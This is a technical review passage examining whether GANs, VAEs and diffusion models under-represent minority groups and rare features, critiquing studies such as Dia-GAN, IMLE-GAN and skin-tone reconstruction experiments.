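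Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, question whether a GAN merely reflects its data. They used the discriminator of a StyleGAN3 trained on FFHQ to score every FFHQ photograph. Of the 100 highest-scoring faces, 74 per cent were white and none were Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Scores rose with brightness, even though very bright images are uncommon in FFHQ. In a second test, on 1,043 faces from an image search, the discriminator gave especially low scores to Black men with long hair.

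Grissom and colleagues present good evidence that StyleGAN3's discriminator treats groups unequally, but they did not count generated faces, so their work doesn't show how this affects each group's share. They argue that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator, which doesn't follow automatically. An ideal discriminator gives an image a high score when the generator makes too few like it, so if StyleGAN3 had dropped Black faces, real photographs of Black people should have scored close to 1. Low scores would instead suggest that the generator makes these faces too often or that the discriminator cannot tell the real photographs from generated ones. However, a real discriminator is not ideal, and low scores also push the generator away from such faces as training continues.

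Most of the more recent audits do not measure how racial shares change between the training data and the output. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) reports that women in a GAN-made face dataset were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. This association between gender and skin tone could have come from the training data. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares faces from eight text-to-image models with the world's population. Six of the models put more than 80 per cent of their faces in the 20 to 39 age group. That is far above the group's share of the world's population, but without the training shares, the comparison cannot show whether the models amplified an imbalance or copied it.

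### Why the professors came out differently

Jain and colleagues found severe losses in minority representation in a DCGAN trained on faces of engineering professors, while Maluleke and colleagues detected none with the samples they had. Both results can be correct because the two teams studied very different networks.

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from the photographs of professors. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues report that Microsoft's classifier labelled 16.5 per cent of the real photographs as female, compared with 14.8 per cent of the faces generated by ProGAN, 11.8 per cent by DCGAN and 3.9 per cent by AdaGAN, a method designed to prevent mode collapse. ProGAN's drop of 1.7 points is small but may be real. The appendix gives the samples as 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and a one-tailed test at that size gives a p-value of about 0.01. The printed p-value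 of 0.09 is closer to what 1,000 real photographs would give. StyleGAN2-ADA is a descendant of ProGAN, so its better result continues a trend already visible in the earlier study.

The FairFace GANs also trained for much longer, each processing 25 million images, compared with about 0.86 million for the professor GANs. The number of photographs is an unlikely explanation, since the FairFace sets were smaller than the professor set (12,000 images against 17,245), although StyleGAN2-ADA, unlike DCGAN, has a defence against overfitting on small sets.

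The size of the baseline sample affects how precisely a study can measure a loss. The FairFace experiment had training sets of known composition and 1,000 rated images from each generator. Jain and colleagues used a baseline of 50 real photographs, and the sampling error from so few could account for much of ProGAN's apparent loss of non-white faces, but not for DCGAN's.

Differences in labeling may also have widened the gap. Jain and colleagues' raters may have counted unclear faces as white. Maluleke and colleagues left such faces out of the calculation, which would hide a drop in a group's share if the generator rendered that group's faces too badly for raters to classify.

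Differences in architecture and training length probably explain most of the disagreement, but the two studies differed in both. Training a DCGAN on the three FairFace sets, once for 0.86 million images and once for 25 million, would separate their effects.

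## VAEs tested on dark skin and on rare features

The studies of professors and of FairFace counted groups in images that GANs had generated from random codes. Published tests of VAEs mostly measure how accurately a model redraws real photographs of a group that was rare in its training data, or whether it can transfer a feature, such as a colour, from the one class of images that had it in training to the other classes. Both kinds of test are relevant to how a VAE treats a minority, but they largely don't measure the minority's share of generated images.

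### Redrawing light and dark skin

López-Pérez, Hauberg and Feragen (2025), in *Are generative models fair?*, trained VAEs on photographs of skin disease from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images from two dermatology atlases. Annotators labelled the skin in each image on the Fitzpatrick scale, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Types 1 and 2 have 7,755 images, while types 5 and 6 have only 2,168, or 13 per cent of the collection.

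In each of ten runs, the team set aside 500 light and 500 dark photographs for testing. From the rest they drew three training sets of 1,668 images: one all light, one half light and half dark, and one all dark. The sets were this size because only 1,668 dark photographs, the scarcer group, remained after the test photographs were removed.

The VAE's training objective added a perceptual loss to the standard one, penalizing differences between a pretrained image classifier's responses to the original image and to its reconstruction. This reduces blur, but it means the model did not train on the likelihood bound alone.

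The team measured quality by having the trained VAE reconstruct each test photograph and averaging the squared pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction. This average is called the reconstruction error, and lower is better.

The error for each skin group fell as the group's share of the training set rose, but light skin had an advantage at every mixture that allowed a fair comparison. When each group supplied half the training images, the error was significantly lower for light skin. A model trained only on light skin did noticeably worse on dark skin than a model trained only on dark skin did on light skin. Even when each group had a model trained only on its own photographs, the error was slightly lower for light skin. López-Pérez and colleagues show these results as box plots and print no averages, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

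The reconstructed images were consistent with the measurements. Reconstructions of light skin looked much the same whichever training set the VAE was trained on, but reconstructions of dark skin varied in colour between training sets and looked best when all the training photographs showed dark skin.

### Why equal numbers did not give equal quality

The gap that remains at 50/50 can't simply be due to a shortage of dark-skinned examples. *Are generative models fair?* considers whether differences in disease contribute to it. The light-skinned examples it prints show clearly outlined lesions, while the dark-skinned ones show diffuse, textured rashes that may be harder to reconstruct. The two groups had a similar mix of broad disease categories, but the mix of specific conditions differed substantially. In a condition-by-condition comparison, the model trained on the balanced set came closest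 to treating the groups equally but still favoured light skin. The paper leaves open how much of the gap is due to skin tone and how much to the condition.

The sampling may also have contributed by making the dark images less varied. The team drew the training sets "with replacement", so the same photograph could be picked more than once. If repeats could occur within a single set, the half-and-half set held about 790 different light photographs but only about 660 different dark ones, because the dark ones came from a much smaller pool. The all-light set would have had about 1,490 different photographs and the all-dark set about 1,050.

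Training was also short, at about 400 weight updates (15 passes through 1,668 images in batches of 64). The team stopped there because the training loss had levelled off, but the overall loss can level off while the model is still improving on a group it learns more slowly.

Finally, squared pixel error depends on the photograph as well as the model. A photograph of a sharp spot on smooth skin is mostly smooth, and any decoder will get the smooth part nearly right. The experiment has no trivial baseline, such as a heavily blurred copy of each photograph. Comparing each group's error with that baseline would show how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the pictures.

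### The model's own uncertainty gave no warning

A VAE's encoder outputs a region of codes for each image, and the width (standard deviation) of that region can serve as a built-in measure of uncertainty. López-Pérez and colleagues tested whether the region is wider for kinds of image the model has rarely seen. They found that the widths had almost the same distribution for light and dark test photographs, even where the reconstruction errors differed. As the training set gained dark images, the widths shrank for both groups.

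The ideal width of a VAE's encoding depends on how much the decoder's picture changes when the code changes, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a larger width for unfamiliar images. In the simplest VAE, with a linear decoder, the ideal width is the same for every image. Finding the group on which a VAE does worse therefore takes group labels and a separate error for each group. This matters a great deal in medicine, since López-Pérez and colleagues note that nearly all the photographs in most public dermatology datasets show light skin. Their all-light training set, which produced the largest gap, reflects the usual situation.

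### What reconstruction error leaves out

A VAE can reconstruct a group's photographs with low error and still rarely generate the group, if the group's codes fill too little of the prior. López-Pérez and colleagues measured quality on real inputs and did not classify random samples, so their result concerns how well a VAE draws a group and provides almost no evidence of how often it generates that group.

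Reconstruction error has some bearing on whether a VAE can generate a group at all, because a decoder that can redraw a group's photographs can draw the group. A low error is stronger evidence than a high one, which could come from the encoder choosing poor codes even if better ones exist.

Smaller groups do not always have higher reconstruction error. *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) trained VAEs on CelebA and examined 60 training faces from each of four groups: young men, young women, old men and old women. The faces with relatively high errors (about 0.05 to 0.06) were mostly young, though young men and young women were the two largest groups. Some old faces had errors of only 0.02 to 0.03.

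They then made slight changes to the input photographs, chosen to move the code as far as possible. Photographs of old women, the smallest group, were the easiest to disrupt, and the VAE tended to redraw them as members of another group. Multiplying the weight on the VAE's KL term by five made the amount of change more equal across groups, but it also made many reconstructions resemble the majority. Jalal and colleagues formalized this failure by asking whether members of each group are equally likely to be reconstructed as members of their own group. These errors came from a deliberate attack, so the VAE may reconstruct ordinary photographs more accurately.

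### Generated skin in newer models

Two newer dermatology studies measure generated images instead of reconstructions, but they use models other than VAEs. Watanabe (2026) trained a diffusion model on skin lesions and computed the FID separately for each age group. The mean FID was 40.56 for ten-year-olds, who supplied 0.35 per cent of the training data, and 25.74 for sixty-year-olds, who supplied 12.5 per cent. However, eighty-year-olds had a better score than forty-year-olds (28.94 against 30.84) despite a smaller share of the data. FID also tends to be higher when there are few real images to compare with, which may explain part of the pattern.

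*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) found no consistent gap between skin tones. It compared images from a hybrid generator, designed for very small and diverse collections, with held-out photographs on three measures. Results were slightly better for medium skin on one measure, dark skin on another and light skin on the third, and the worst FID was 1.22 times the best. The light-skin advantage in the VAE experiment is therefore not inherent to photographs of skin, though this system was built for fairness and so was more likely to avoid such a gap.

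### A feature that occurs in one class only

*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) compared a plain GAN, a standard VAE and a simple diffusion model on the same data to test whether a model that has seen a feature in only one class of images can apply it to other classes. The digit experiments used 60,000 images and five features: green ink instead of red, a fracture in the stroke, swelling, thickening and thinning. In each experiment only the 1s, or only the 2s, had the feature. The car experiment used photographs of only white Volkswagens and black Toyotas.

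For each case, the researchers also trained the same kind of model on a balanced dataset, in which half the images of every class had the feature. They generated 1,000 images from each trained model and used classifiers to label each image by class and by whether it had the feature. The models never received these labels.

The comparison for each class is a z-test:

z = (P_skewed − P_balanced) / √(P_balanced × (1 − P_balanced) / n)

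P_skewed is the proportion of a class's images that have the feature when the model trained on skewed data, P_balanced is the same proportion after balanced training, and n is the number of images. The score is the number of standard errors between the two proportions. For example, the GAN made 87 per cent of its 1s green after skewed training and 35 per cent after balanced training. The published score is 17.05, which fits an n of about 245, presumably the number of 1s among the 1,000 images. A score above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 counts as "memorized", meaning that the feature stayed tied to its class. A score between those limits counts as "learned".

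#### Cars

The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts for cars. In the training data, all Volkswagens and no Toyotas were white. A model that treated make and colour as independent would generate the same share of white cars for both makes.

| Model | White among Volkswagens | White among Toyotas | Images that break the training pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 71% | 24% | 267 of 1,000 |
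| GAN | 74% | 21% | 241 of 1,000 |
| GAN with the partial fix | 73% | 12% | 196 of 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | 57% | 6% | 191 of 1,000 |

Every model mostly kept the pairing of colour and make. The VAE broke the pairing most often, but the difference between 267 and 241 could easily be due to chance. The difference between the VAE and the diffusion model is too large to be due to chance.

However, classifier errors could also produce this result. The classifiers were more than 92 per cent accurate on real images and about five points less accurate on generated ones. If the make and colour classifiers were each right 90 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of images would appear to break the pairing even if the model never broke it. That would account for almost all of the diffusion model's 191. VAE images are the blurriest of the three and so the most likely to be misclassified, which could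 explain the VAE's lead. The paper rejects this explanation because accuracy stayed high on the output of all the models, but a difference of a few points would be enough.

#### Digits

Ten digits, five features and two choices of class give 100 comparisons for each model, though some have no published score. The VAE counted as having "learned" the feature in 21 of them, the GAN in nine and the diffusion model in one. *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* concludes that GANs and diffusion models memorize more than VAEs do.

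The benchmark makes this conclusion doubtful. In the skewed digit data, only one of the ten digits has the feature, the colour green, so about a tenth of all the images are green. A model that separated colour from shape perfectly and kept both at their overall frequencies would make a tenth of the images of each digit green. The test compares this with a model that made about half the images of each digit green. For 100 images of one digit, the score would be (0.1 − 0.5)/0.05, or −8, so the ideal model would fail on every digit. To pass, a model would have to make about half its images green, which nothing in the skewed data supports. The car experiment does not have this flaw, because about half the cars were white in both datasets.

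The VAE's passes also cluster in one feature, with 12 of the 21 for fractures, which are small breaks in the stroke. Across all ten digits, the VAE's fracture score was −2.21 when the 1s had the feature and −4.27 when the 2s had it, against about −20 for the GAN and the diffusion model. So the VAE made fractured digits almost as often when they were a tenth of its training data as when they were half, and it probably did not learn the feature. More likely, its blur hid the breaks or made false ones, so the classifier gave similar answers either way.

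#### A partial fix for the GAN

To find the source of the GAN's behaviour, the researchers tested its discriminator on real images that it had not trained on. Its loss was the same for digits with and without the feature after balanced training, but differed after skewed training. The discriminator had begun to use the pairing of colour and digit as evidence that an image was real, which would penalize the generator for any digit in the wrong colour.

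As a remedy, they tried spectral decoupling, which keeps any one cue from dominating the discriminator's raw score by adding a penalty proportional to the square of that score for real images. They applied it for the first 80 of 200 epochs, then removed it so that image quality could recover. The number of passes rose from 9 to 12. It increased from three to eight when the 1s had the feature, but fell from six to four when the 2s did. On cars the pairing became tighter, and the number of images that broke it fell from 241 to 196. The paper's claim that the method helps "to a certain extent" is fair for the digits but not for the cars.

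### When GANs and VAEs make new combinations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, ran an earlier comparison of a GAN and a VAE with a cleaner measure. They trained both on images made from known combinations of features, such as the size, position and colouring of a disc, or the digits in a handwritten three-digit number. The training data held only some of the possible combinations. They then measured recall, here the fraction of the training combinations that the model also generated, and precision, the fraction of generated combinations that had occurred in training.

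Both models had very high recall, so neither lost modes. Precision depended on how many combinations the training data contained. With 10 to 20, both models generated almost exactly those combinations and very few others. With around 80 to 100, both began to generate many combinations that were not in the training data. Making the GAN eight times larger did not change this, and neither did doubling or halving the data.

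These results may explain those of the rare-factor study. Its cars came in two combinations and its coloured digits in ten, and with that few combinations Zhao and colleagues' models also copied the ones in their training data. A dataset of people has far more variety, so a model trained on it might recombine features more freely. But a single strong pairing within a varied dataset is a slightly different case. Zhao and colleagues came closest to it with pictures of simple objects, in which one shape appeared in only a quarter of the possible colours. With 16 combinations, the models rarely gave the shape a new colour. With 81, the shape appeared in all the colours almost evenly. In both cases, each shape made up about the same share of the output as of the training data, so recombination changed which features appeared together but not how often each appeared.

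The equal recall of the GAN and the VAE does not show that GANs in general cover modes as well as VAEs do. The GAN was WGAN-GP, which Zhao and colleagues chose because DCGANs "suffer from severe mode missing". That agrees with Jain's experiment on coloured shapes, in which one DCGAN never made 45 of 81 combinations. The threshold for recall was also low, since a combination counted as present even if the model made it at only a tenth of its training rate. And the combinations in Zhao's training data were equally common, so none was a minority.

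Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on discs that were either 30 or 40 per cent red. The models merged the two kinds and most often drew discs that were 35 per cent red, which the data never contained. When the two values were 30 and 90 per cent, the models drew both kinds. By analogy, even a model with full coverage may be more likely to blend a minority into the majority when the two differ only slightly. Zhao and colleagues tested this on one feature at a time and not on faces.

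### Pairings of group and role

A green 1 stands in for a common problem. If every engineer in a dataset is a man and every nurse a woman, a model can learn the images well and still never draw a female engineer. *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* states that copying the training distribution "is not what we aim for". Its example is Brugada syndrome, a rare heart disorder. Most recordings of the disorder come from patients aged 30 to 50, but children can have it too, so a useful generator would also be able to produce recordings of children with the pattern.

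Mode coverage does not help with this, because the combination is missing from the training data. If the goal is to match the proportions in that data, a model that generates a female engineer is making a mistake, but the likelihood penalty is small. If a model trained on the cars put half its output into pairings it had never seen, every pairing it had seen would have half its ideal probability, which adds one bit per image to the loss. For a 64×64 colour image, that is less than 0.0001 bits per dimension. The objective mildly favours copying the training pairings, but the network's design probably has more influence on how the model handles unseen combinations.

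Recombination is not always desirable. Zhao and colleagues point out that some objects only come in certain colours, so a model that combines features freely will generate impossible ones. A medical generator that could put any disease in any body would produce some patients who cannot exist. Images alone are not enough to tell an accidental pairing from a real constraint, so a person has to decide which pairings the model should break.

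Older work on faces shows such pairings inside models trained by likelihood. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) computed a "smile" direction in the code space of a VAE trained on CelebA by subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Women smiled in 58 per cent of their photographs and men in 42 per cent, so adding a smile to a face also changed its apparent gender. Giving equal weight to smiling and unsmiling men and women before computing the direction removed the effect without retraining, so this VAE had represented smiling and gender separately enough to change one without the other. Smiling men and unsmiling women were both common in its data, unlike the green digits.

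*Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) found a starker case in deep generative models of faces, especially flow-based ones, which compute the likelihood exactly rather than using the VAE's lower bound. Moving faces of different genders and races along the "attractive" direction turned them into young, white-skinned women with long blonde or red hair. Training with an exact likelihood objective had preserved the association between attractiveness and these features in CelebA's labels.

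### The missing count

No study appears to have directly measured how often VAEs generate minority groups. An experiment like the one Maluleke and colleagues ran on StyleGAN2-ADA could do this by training a VAE on faces of known demographic composition, generating faces from codes drawn from the prior, and labeling them. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) counts attributes in this way for a GAN and diffusion models, but not for a VAE.

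Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a chain of generators, each after the first on its predecessor's output, and labelled 1,000 samples from each. On FairFace, the first generator already produced too few faces from the non-white groups. On CelebA, the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0 per cent. The study shows that small losses can compound when synthetic images become training data, but it does not compare a VAE with a GAN.

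The car and digit experiments give some indirect evidence about VAE samples, because their scores depend on what each model generated after balanced training. The published scores for cars imply that the VAE then made about 47 per cent of its cars white, the GAN 44 per cent and the diffusion model 27 per cent. The correct share was 50 per cent, so the VAE came closest. In one digit experiment, however, the VAE's overall colour score was −75.3, which is possible with 1,000 images only if at least 85 per cent of its digits were green after balanced training. The paper describes its baselines as close to one half in most cases, so either this baseline was an exception or the score is a misprint.

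A proper test would need only about 900 labelled images each from the training data and the VAE to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the minority's share from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Labelling would be the harder part, because the blur that made the birthday test unusable on VAE faces would also leave raters unsure of a face's group. If raters discard unclear faces, and the minority's faces are blurrier, the test will overestimate the minority's loss. A VAE with a stronger decoder would make the labels more reliable, and training a GAN on the same photographs would show whether any difference comes from the type of model.

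## Adding a reconstruction loss to a GAN to cover minority groups

Several methods add a VAE-style reconstruction error to a GAN's training objective to try to improve coverage while keeping the images sharp. Yu and colleagues designed one of these, IMLE-GAN, to better include minority groups. They treat inclusion as coverage, so a model includes a group if it can generate something close to each of the group's photographs.

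### Matching generated images to photographs

A GAN's training does not guarantee any photograph a similar generated image. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), which Ke Li and Jitendra Malik introduced in 2018, starts from the photographs instead. In IMLE-GAN the matching works as follows:

1. The program draws a pool of latent codes, ten for every training photograph, and generates an image from each.
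2. For each photograph, it finds the most similar generated image in the pool and keeps that image's code.
3. Training changes the generator so that the image from this code looks more like the photograph.
4. After 20 passes through the data, the program draws a new pool and matches again.

If the pool contains no bald men, a photograph of a bald man still has a nearest image, perhaps a man with very short hair, and training gradually removes the hair. According to *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (2025), this procedure approximately maximizes the likelihood under reasonable conditions, so like forward KL it penalizes missing data heavily. But a generated image that is nearest to no photograph adds nothing to the loss, however unrealistic it looks. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the GAN's discriminator, which scores every generated image. The combined objective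 is

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) + λ L_rec + β L_itp

V is the usual GAN formula. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the average of ‖F(G(z*)) − F(x)‖², where x is a photograph, z* is its matched code and F converts an image into a list of features. The interpolation loss, L_itp, mixes the matched codes of two photographs, for example 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other, and penalizes the resulting image for differing from each photograph, weighted in the same proportions.

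Mixing codes prevents the generator from fitting little besides the matched codes, which the IMLE part of the training reuses for 20 passes while the GAN part uses fresh codes at every step. The choice of F affected the FID more than mixing codes did. Adding the original IMLE, which compares pixels, to StyleGAN2 gave an FID of 34.94. Yu and colleagues replaced the pixel comparison with LPIPS, which uses a trained network's features to approximate how different two images look to people. This cut the FID to 12.30, and mixing codes lowered it to 11.56.

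A second version of the method targets a minority group that the developer chooses. It computes the two added losses only on that group's photographs. The discriminator still trains on the whole dataset.

### Results on CelebA

Yu and colleagues trained on 30,000 CelebA photographs at 128×128 pixels. CelebA has labels for 40 yes-or-no facial attributes, and most are far from balanced, with 29 appearing in fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the photographs.

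They measured how well StyleGAN2 covered each attribute with a retrieval error. For each photograph, a program searches for the latent code that produces the closest image and records the LPIPS distance between the two. They then ranked the attributes by a combined score for rarity and diversity, where diversity is how much the photographs with an attribute differ from one another. This ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking by retrieval error, where 1 would mean an identical order. Because the score adds rarity to diversity, the correlation does not show how much rarity matters alone. Part of the correlation may also come from the search, since an unusual hat is harder to match closely than a bare forehead with any generator.

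The minority tests use four arbitrarily chosen groups, each with at most 6 per cent of the photographs. The table gives recall on photographs not used in training. This recall is calculated with an older method than the one used for R3GAN, so the values are not comparable with R3GAN's. The older method sorts the features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and compares how the two sets spread over them.

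| Group (share of the photographs) | StyleGAN2 | IMLE-GAN, general | IMLE-GAN, group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses (6%) | 0.589 | 0.708 | 0.892 |
| Bald (2%) | 0.424 | 0.670 | 0.810 |
| Narrow eyes and heavy makeup (4%) | 0.577 | 0.621 | 0.696 |
| Bags under the eyes, high cheekbones and "attractive" (4%) | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.809 |

The general model improved recall for every group, and naming the group improved it further. Rarity only partly explains StyleGAN2's scores. The last two groups are equally rare, but StyleGAN2 covered one of them much better, nearly matching its recall on the whole dataset (0.741). Eyeglasses are more common than either combination, but their recall was close to that of the worse one.

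Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, reached a similar conclusion about face generators trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Stronger privacy disproportionately damaged some under-represented groups, but it also damaged several common attributes and left some rare ones comparatively unharmed.

The retrieval errors are less favourable to the named-group version. For bald faces, naming the group cut the error on training photographs from 0.269 to 0.189, but the error on unseen photographs stayed at 0.273. For the two 4 per cent groups, the error fell by about 0.05 on training photographs and by 0.004 or less on unseen ones. Only eyeglasses clearly improved on unseen photographs, from 0.308 to 0.288. The model probably memorized some of its training photographs, since it reproduced them much better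 but hardly improved on most unseen ones. This would not be surprising with about 600 bald photographs in the training set.

The large gains in recall are hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues do not explain how they selected the generated images they compared with each group's photographs. If they used random samples, recall could have risen because the model generated the group more often, even if its images of that group were no more varied.

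Overall image quality, as measured by FID on the training set, worsened from 9.37 for StyleGAN2 to 11.56 for the general model, and to between 13.3 and 15.2 for the four named-group versions. Yu and colleagues describe the compromise in quality as little or none. The precision results support this, since precision rose from 0.855 to 0.927 for the general model and stayed above StyleGAN2's in all four named-group versions. But an FID up to 62 per cent higher is a substantial change, and FID depends on the mix of images as well as their quality.

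### Other hybrids of VAE and GAN

Yu and colleagues compared IMLE-GAN with older hybrids, all rebuilt on the StyleGAN2 architecture. VAEGAN uses one network as both the decoder of a VAE and the generator of a GAN. α-GAN also reconstructs training images through an encoder. The figures below are for the training photographs, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| Method | Recall | Retrieval error | FID |
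|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.730 | 0.303 | 9.37 |
| VAEGAN, discriminator features | 0.782 | 0.310 | 18.26 |
| VAEGAN, Inception features | 0.687 | 0.298 | 8.35 |
| VAEGAN, pixels | 0.573 | 0.323 | 28.89 |
| VAEGAN, LPIPS features | 0.572 | 0.318 | 24.10 |
| ALI | 0.688 | 0.298 | 10.09 |
| α-GAN | 0.757 | 0.267 | 12.65 |
| VEEGAN | 0.660 | 0.260 | 16.34 |
| IMLE-GAN | 0.849 | 0.255 | 11.56 |

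In Yu and colleagues' paper, adding a reconstruction loss to a GAN did not reliably improve coverage, and the effect depended on how the loss measured the difference between two images. The main comparison includes only the LPIPS version of VAEGAN, which had a recall of 0.572 against StyleGAN2's 0.730. In the supplement, the original VAEGAN, which compares the discriminator's features, had a higher recall than StyleGAN2, but its FID was nearly twice as high. The other three versions had lower recall than StyleGAN2.

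Results on stacked digits also do not carry over to faces. VEEGAN covered more of the 1,000 digit modes than StyleGAN2, but its recall on CelebA was lower. Its retrieval error was among the lowest in the table, so recall and retrieval error also give conflicting results about coverage.

Yu and colleagues blame the encoder for the older hybrids' weaknesses. VAEGAN's generator learns to rebuild photographs from the encoder's codes, but those codes can drift away from the bell curve used to generate new images. In VEEGAN, the encoder can absorb much of the training signal before it reaches the generator. IMLE has no encoder and takes its codes directly from the bell curve. Yu and colleagues tuned the rival methods themselves, mostly by setting each added loss to a fixed fraction of the GAN loss, so more careful tuning might have improved some of their results.

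Kuo, Garcia and colleagues (2022) studied patient records rather than images in *Generating Synthetic Clinical Data That Capture Class Imbalanced Distributions*. They found that a plain GAN trained on HIV patients' records produced mostly men labelled Caucasian or "other", while a version with a VAE and a store of encoded real records produced men and women of every ethnic category.

### Coverage without a target share

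The evidence that IMLE-GAN reduces unfairness is weaker than the evidence that it improves coverage. The minority groups in the tests are defined by facial attributes, and none is a race or a gender. The version that targets a named group also needs someone to choose the group and label its photographs, and the choice can make coverage of the other attributes less even. When Yu and colleagues chose the group with narrow eyes and heavy makeup, the retrieval error varied more across the 40 attributes than it did for plain StyleGAN2, on both training and unseen photographs.

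Yu and colleagues never counted how often a group appeared in random samples from a model trained on faces, which is the biggest gap in their work. The matching step gives little reason to expect a group to appear at its training share. In the general model, the roughly 600 bald photographs match at most that many of the pool's 300,000 codes, or 0.2 per cent. If every matched code produced a bald face and no other code did, bald faces would appear at a tenth of their training share, and the reconstruction loss could still be low.

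In the version that names baldness, the pool holds only ten codes for each bald photograph, about 6,000 in all. The reconstruction loss therefore pulls up to a tenth of randomly drawn codes towards bald faces, five times their share of the data, while the discriminator pushes the share back towards 2 per cent. Most newly drawn codes fall between the matched codes, so neither figure predicts the final share. But the named-group versions may well over-produce their group, which would help to explain their worse FIDs.

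*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that no architecture guarantees faithful subgroups and that each one needs its own evaluation. That evaluation would have been easy for IMLE-GAN. Running an eyeglasses classifier on the training photographs and on a few thousand random samples would have given the share of images with eyeglasses in each set, and the two shares could then have been compared.

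### Reweighting photographs that a GAN neglects

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, did count attributes in random samples. Their method, Dia-GAN, needs no group labels and no reconstruction loss. It uses the discriminator's output D(x) to estimate how under-represented each training photograph is:

LDR(x) = log(D(x) / (1 − D(x)))

An ideal discriminator's logit for a photograph x is the log of the ratio of the data's density at x to the generator's, so a high logit means that the generator underrepresents photographs like x. A single reading is unreliable, so Lee and colleagues record the logit 50 times for each photograph near the end of a first training phase, which lasts 80 per cent of the training. A photograph's score is the mean of these readings plus a multiple of their standard deviation. They include the standard deviation because the discriminator's output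 fluctuates more on photographs with rare features.

In the remaining 20 per cent of training, the program draws photographs in proportion to their scores. The highest score is at most 50 times the lowest. If every image in a 1 per cent minority had the highest score and every other image the lowest, the minority would make up about a third of the real images the discriminator receives.

A final step corrects this distortion. A second discriminator, trained on photographs sampled at their normal rates, estimates which generated images are too common, and the program discards some of them. The method is therefore designed to match each group's share of the training data, so a group that is rare there should remain rare in the output.

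Lee and colleagues first tested Dia-GAN on handwritten digits, of which 90, 95 or 99 per cent were red and the rest green. To measure coverage, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on each GAN's output and then had it rebuild real green digits. A high error means that the GAN produced few digits like them.

| Method | 99% red | 95% red | 90% red |
|---|---|---|---|
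| Plain GAN | 0.838 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| PacGAN | 0.810 | 0.244 | 0.233 |
| IMLE-GAN | 0.812 | 0.274 | 0.216 |
| Dia-GAN | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.197 |

With 99 per cent red digits, only Dia-GAN generated green ones. At 95 and 90 per cent, the plain GAN also generated them, though poorly, and Dia-GAN's advantage was small. In a second test, with digits as the majority and pictures of clothing as the minority, Dia-GAN again had the lowest error at all three levels, but by narrower margins (0.264 against 0.290 for the plain GAN at 99 per cent).

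IMLE-GAN is meant to give every training image a nearby sample, but its failure at 99 per cent shows that this coverage guarantee can fail in practice. However, Lee and colleagues ran it with Inception features, taken from a network that classifies photographs. In Yu and colleagues' own tests on CelebA, IMLE-GAN had a recall of 0.704 with Inception features and 0.849 with LPIPS, so Lee and colleagues' test may understate what the best version could do.

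#### Group shares in faces

Lee and colleagues then measured how often rare features appeared in faces generated by two GANs, with and without the reweighting. They used SNGAN for CelebA and StyleGAN2 for FFHQ.

| Group | Training share | Plain GAN | Dia-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald (CelebA) | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Eyeglasses (CelebA) | 6.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Hat (CelebA) | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
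| Moustache (CelebA) | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Black (FFHQ) | 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Indian (FFHQ) | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Middle Eastern (FFHQ) | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Every group fell below its training share in the plain GANs, and the reweighting made up only part of the shortfall. The CelebA shortfalls are probably exaggerated, because the training shares come from the dataset's labels and the generated shares from classifiers. Lee and colleagues required each classifier to be at least 95 per cent accurate, but a classifier that never detected a moustache would be 95.8 per cent accurate on CelebA. The classifiers may therefore miss many moustaches even in real images. The comparison between the plain GAN and Dia-GAN is more reliable, since the same classifier labelled both.

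The FFHQ rows do not have this flaw, because the same race classifier labelled both the photographs and the generated faces. By that classifier's labels, StyleGAN2 reduced the Black share by more than a third. Maluleke and colleagues detected no such loss for StyleGAN2-ADA, though their 1,000 images were too few to rule out a loss of up to 30 per cent. Training length may explain the rest of the difference. Lee and colleagues' StyleGAN2 processed 4 million images during training, against 25 million for each of the FairFace generators, and its FID of 14.07 suggests that its training was far from complete.

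Dia-GAN raised recall for Black faces from 0.27 to 0.30, meaning that the generated faces came close to more of the real Black faces in the data. However, the share of Black faces among the generated images did not change. This is evidence that better coverage of a group need not raise its share.

The reweighting also worsened the results for typical faces. Lee and colleagues computed FID separately for the 5,000 CelebA photographs with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. FID improved from 50.25 to 42.33 for the neglected, high-scoring photographs and worsened from 17.25 to 23.17 for the well-covered, low-scoring ones.

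### IMLE since 2025

Recent work on IMLE has mostly dropped the discriminator. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with IMLE alone on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. They replaced the small network that prepares each latent code with one that refines the code repeatedly. The generator's recall was 0.592, compared with 0.495 for the best diffusion model they tested and 0.362 for a GAN called StyleSwin, though both had better FIDs.

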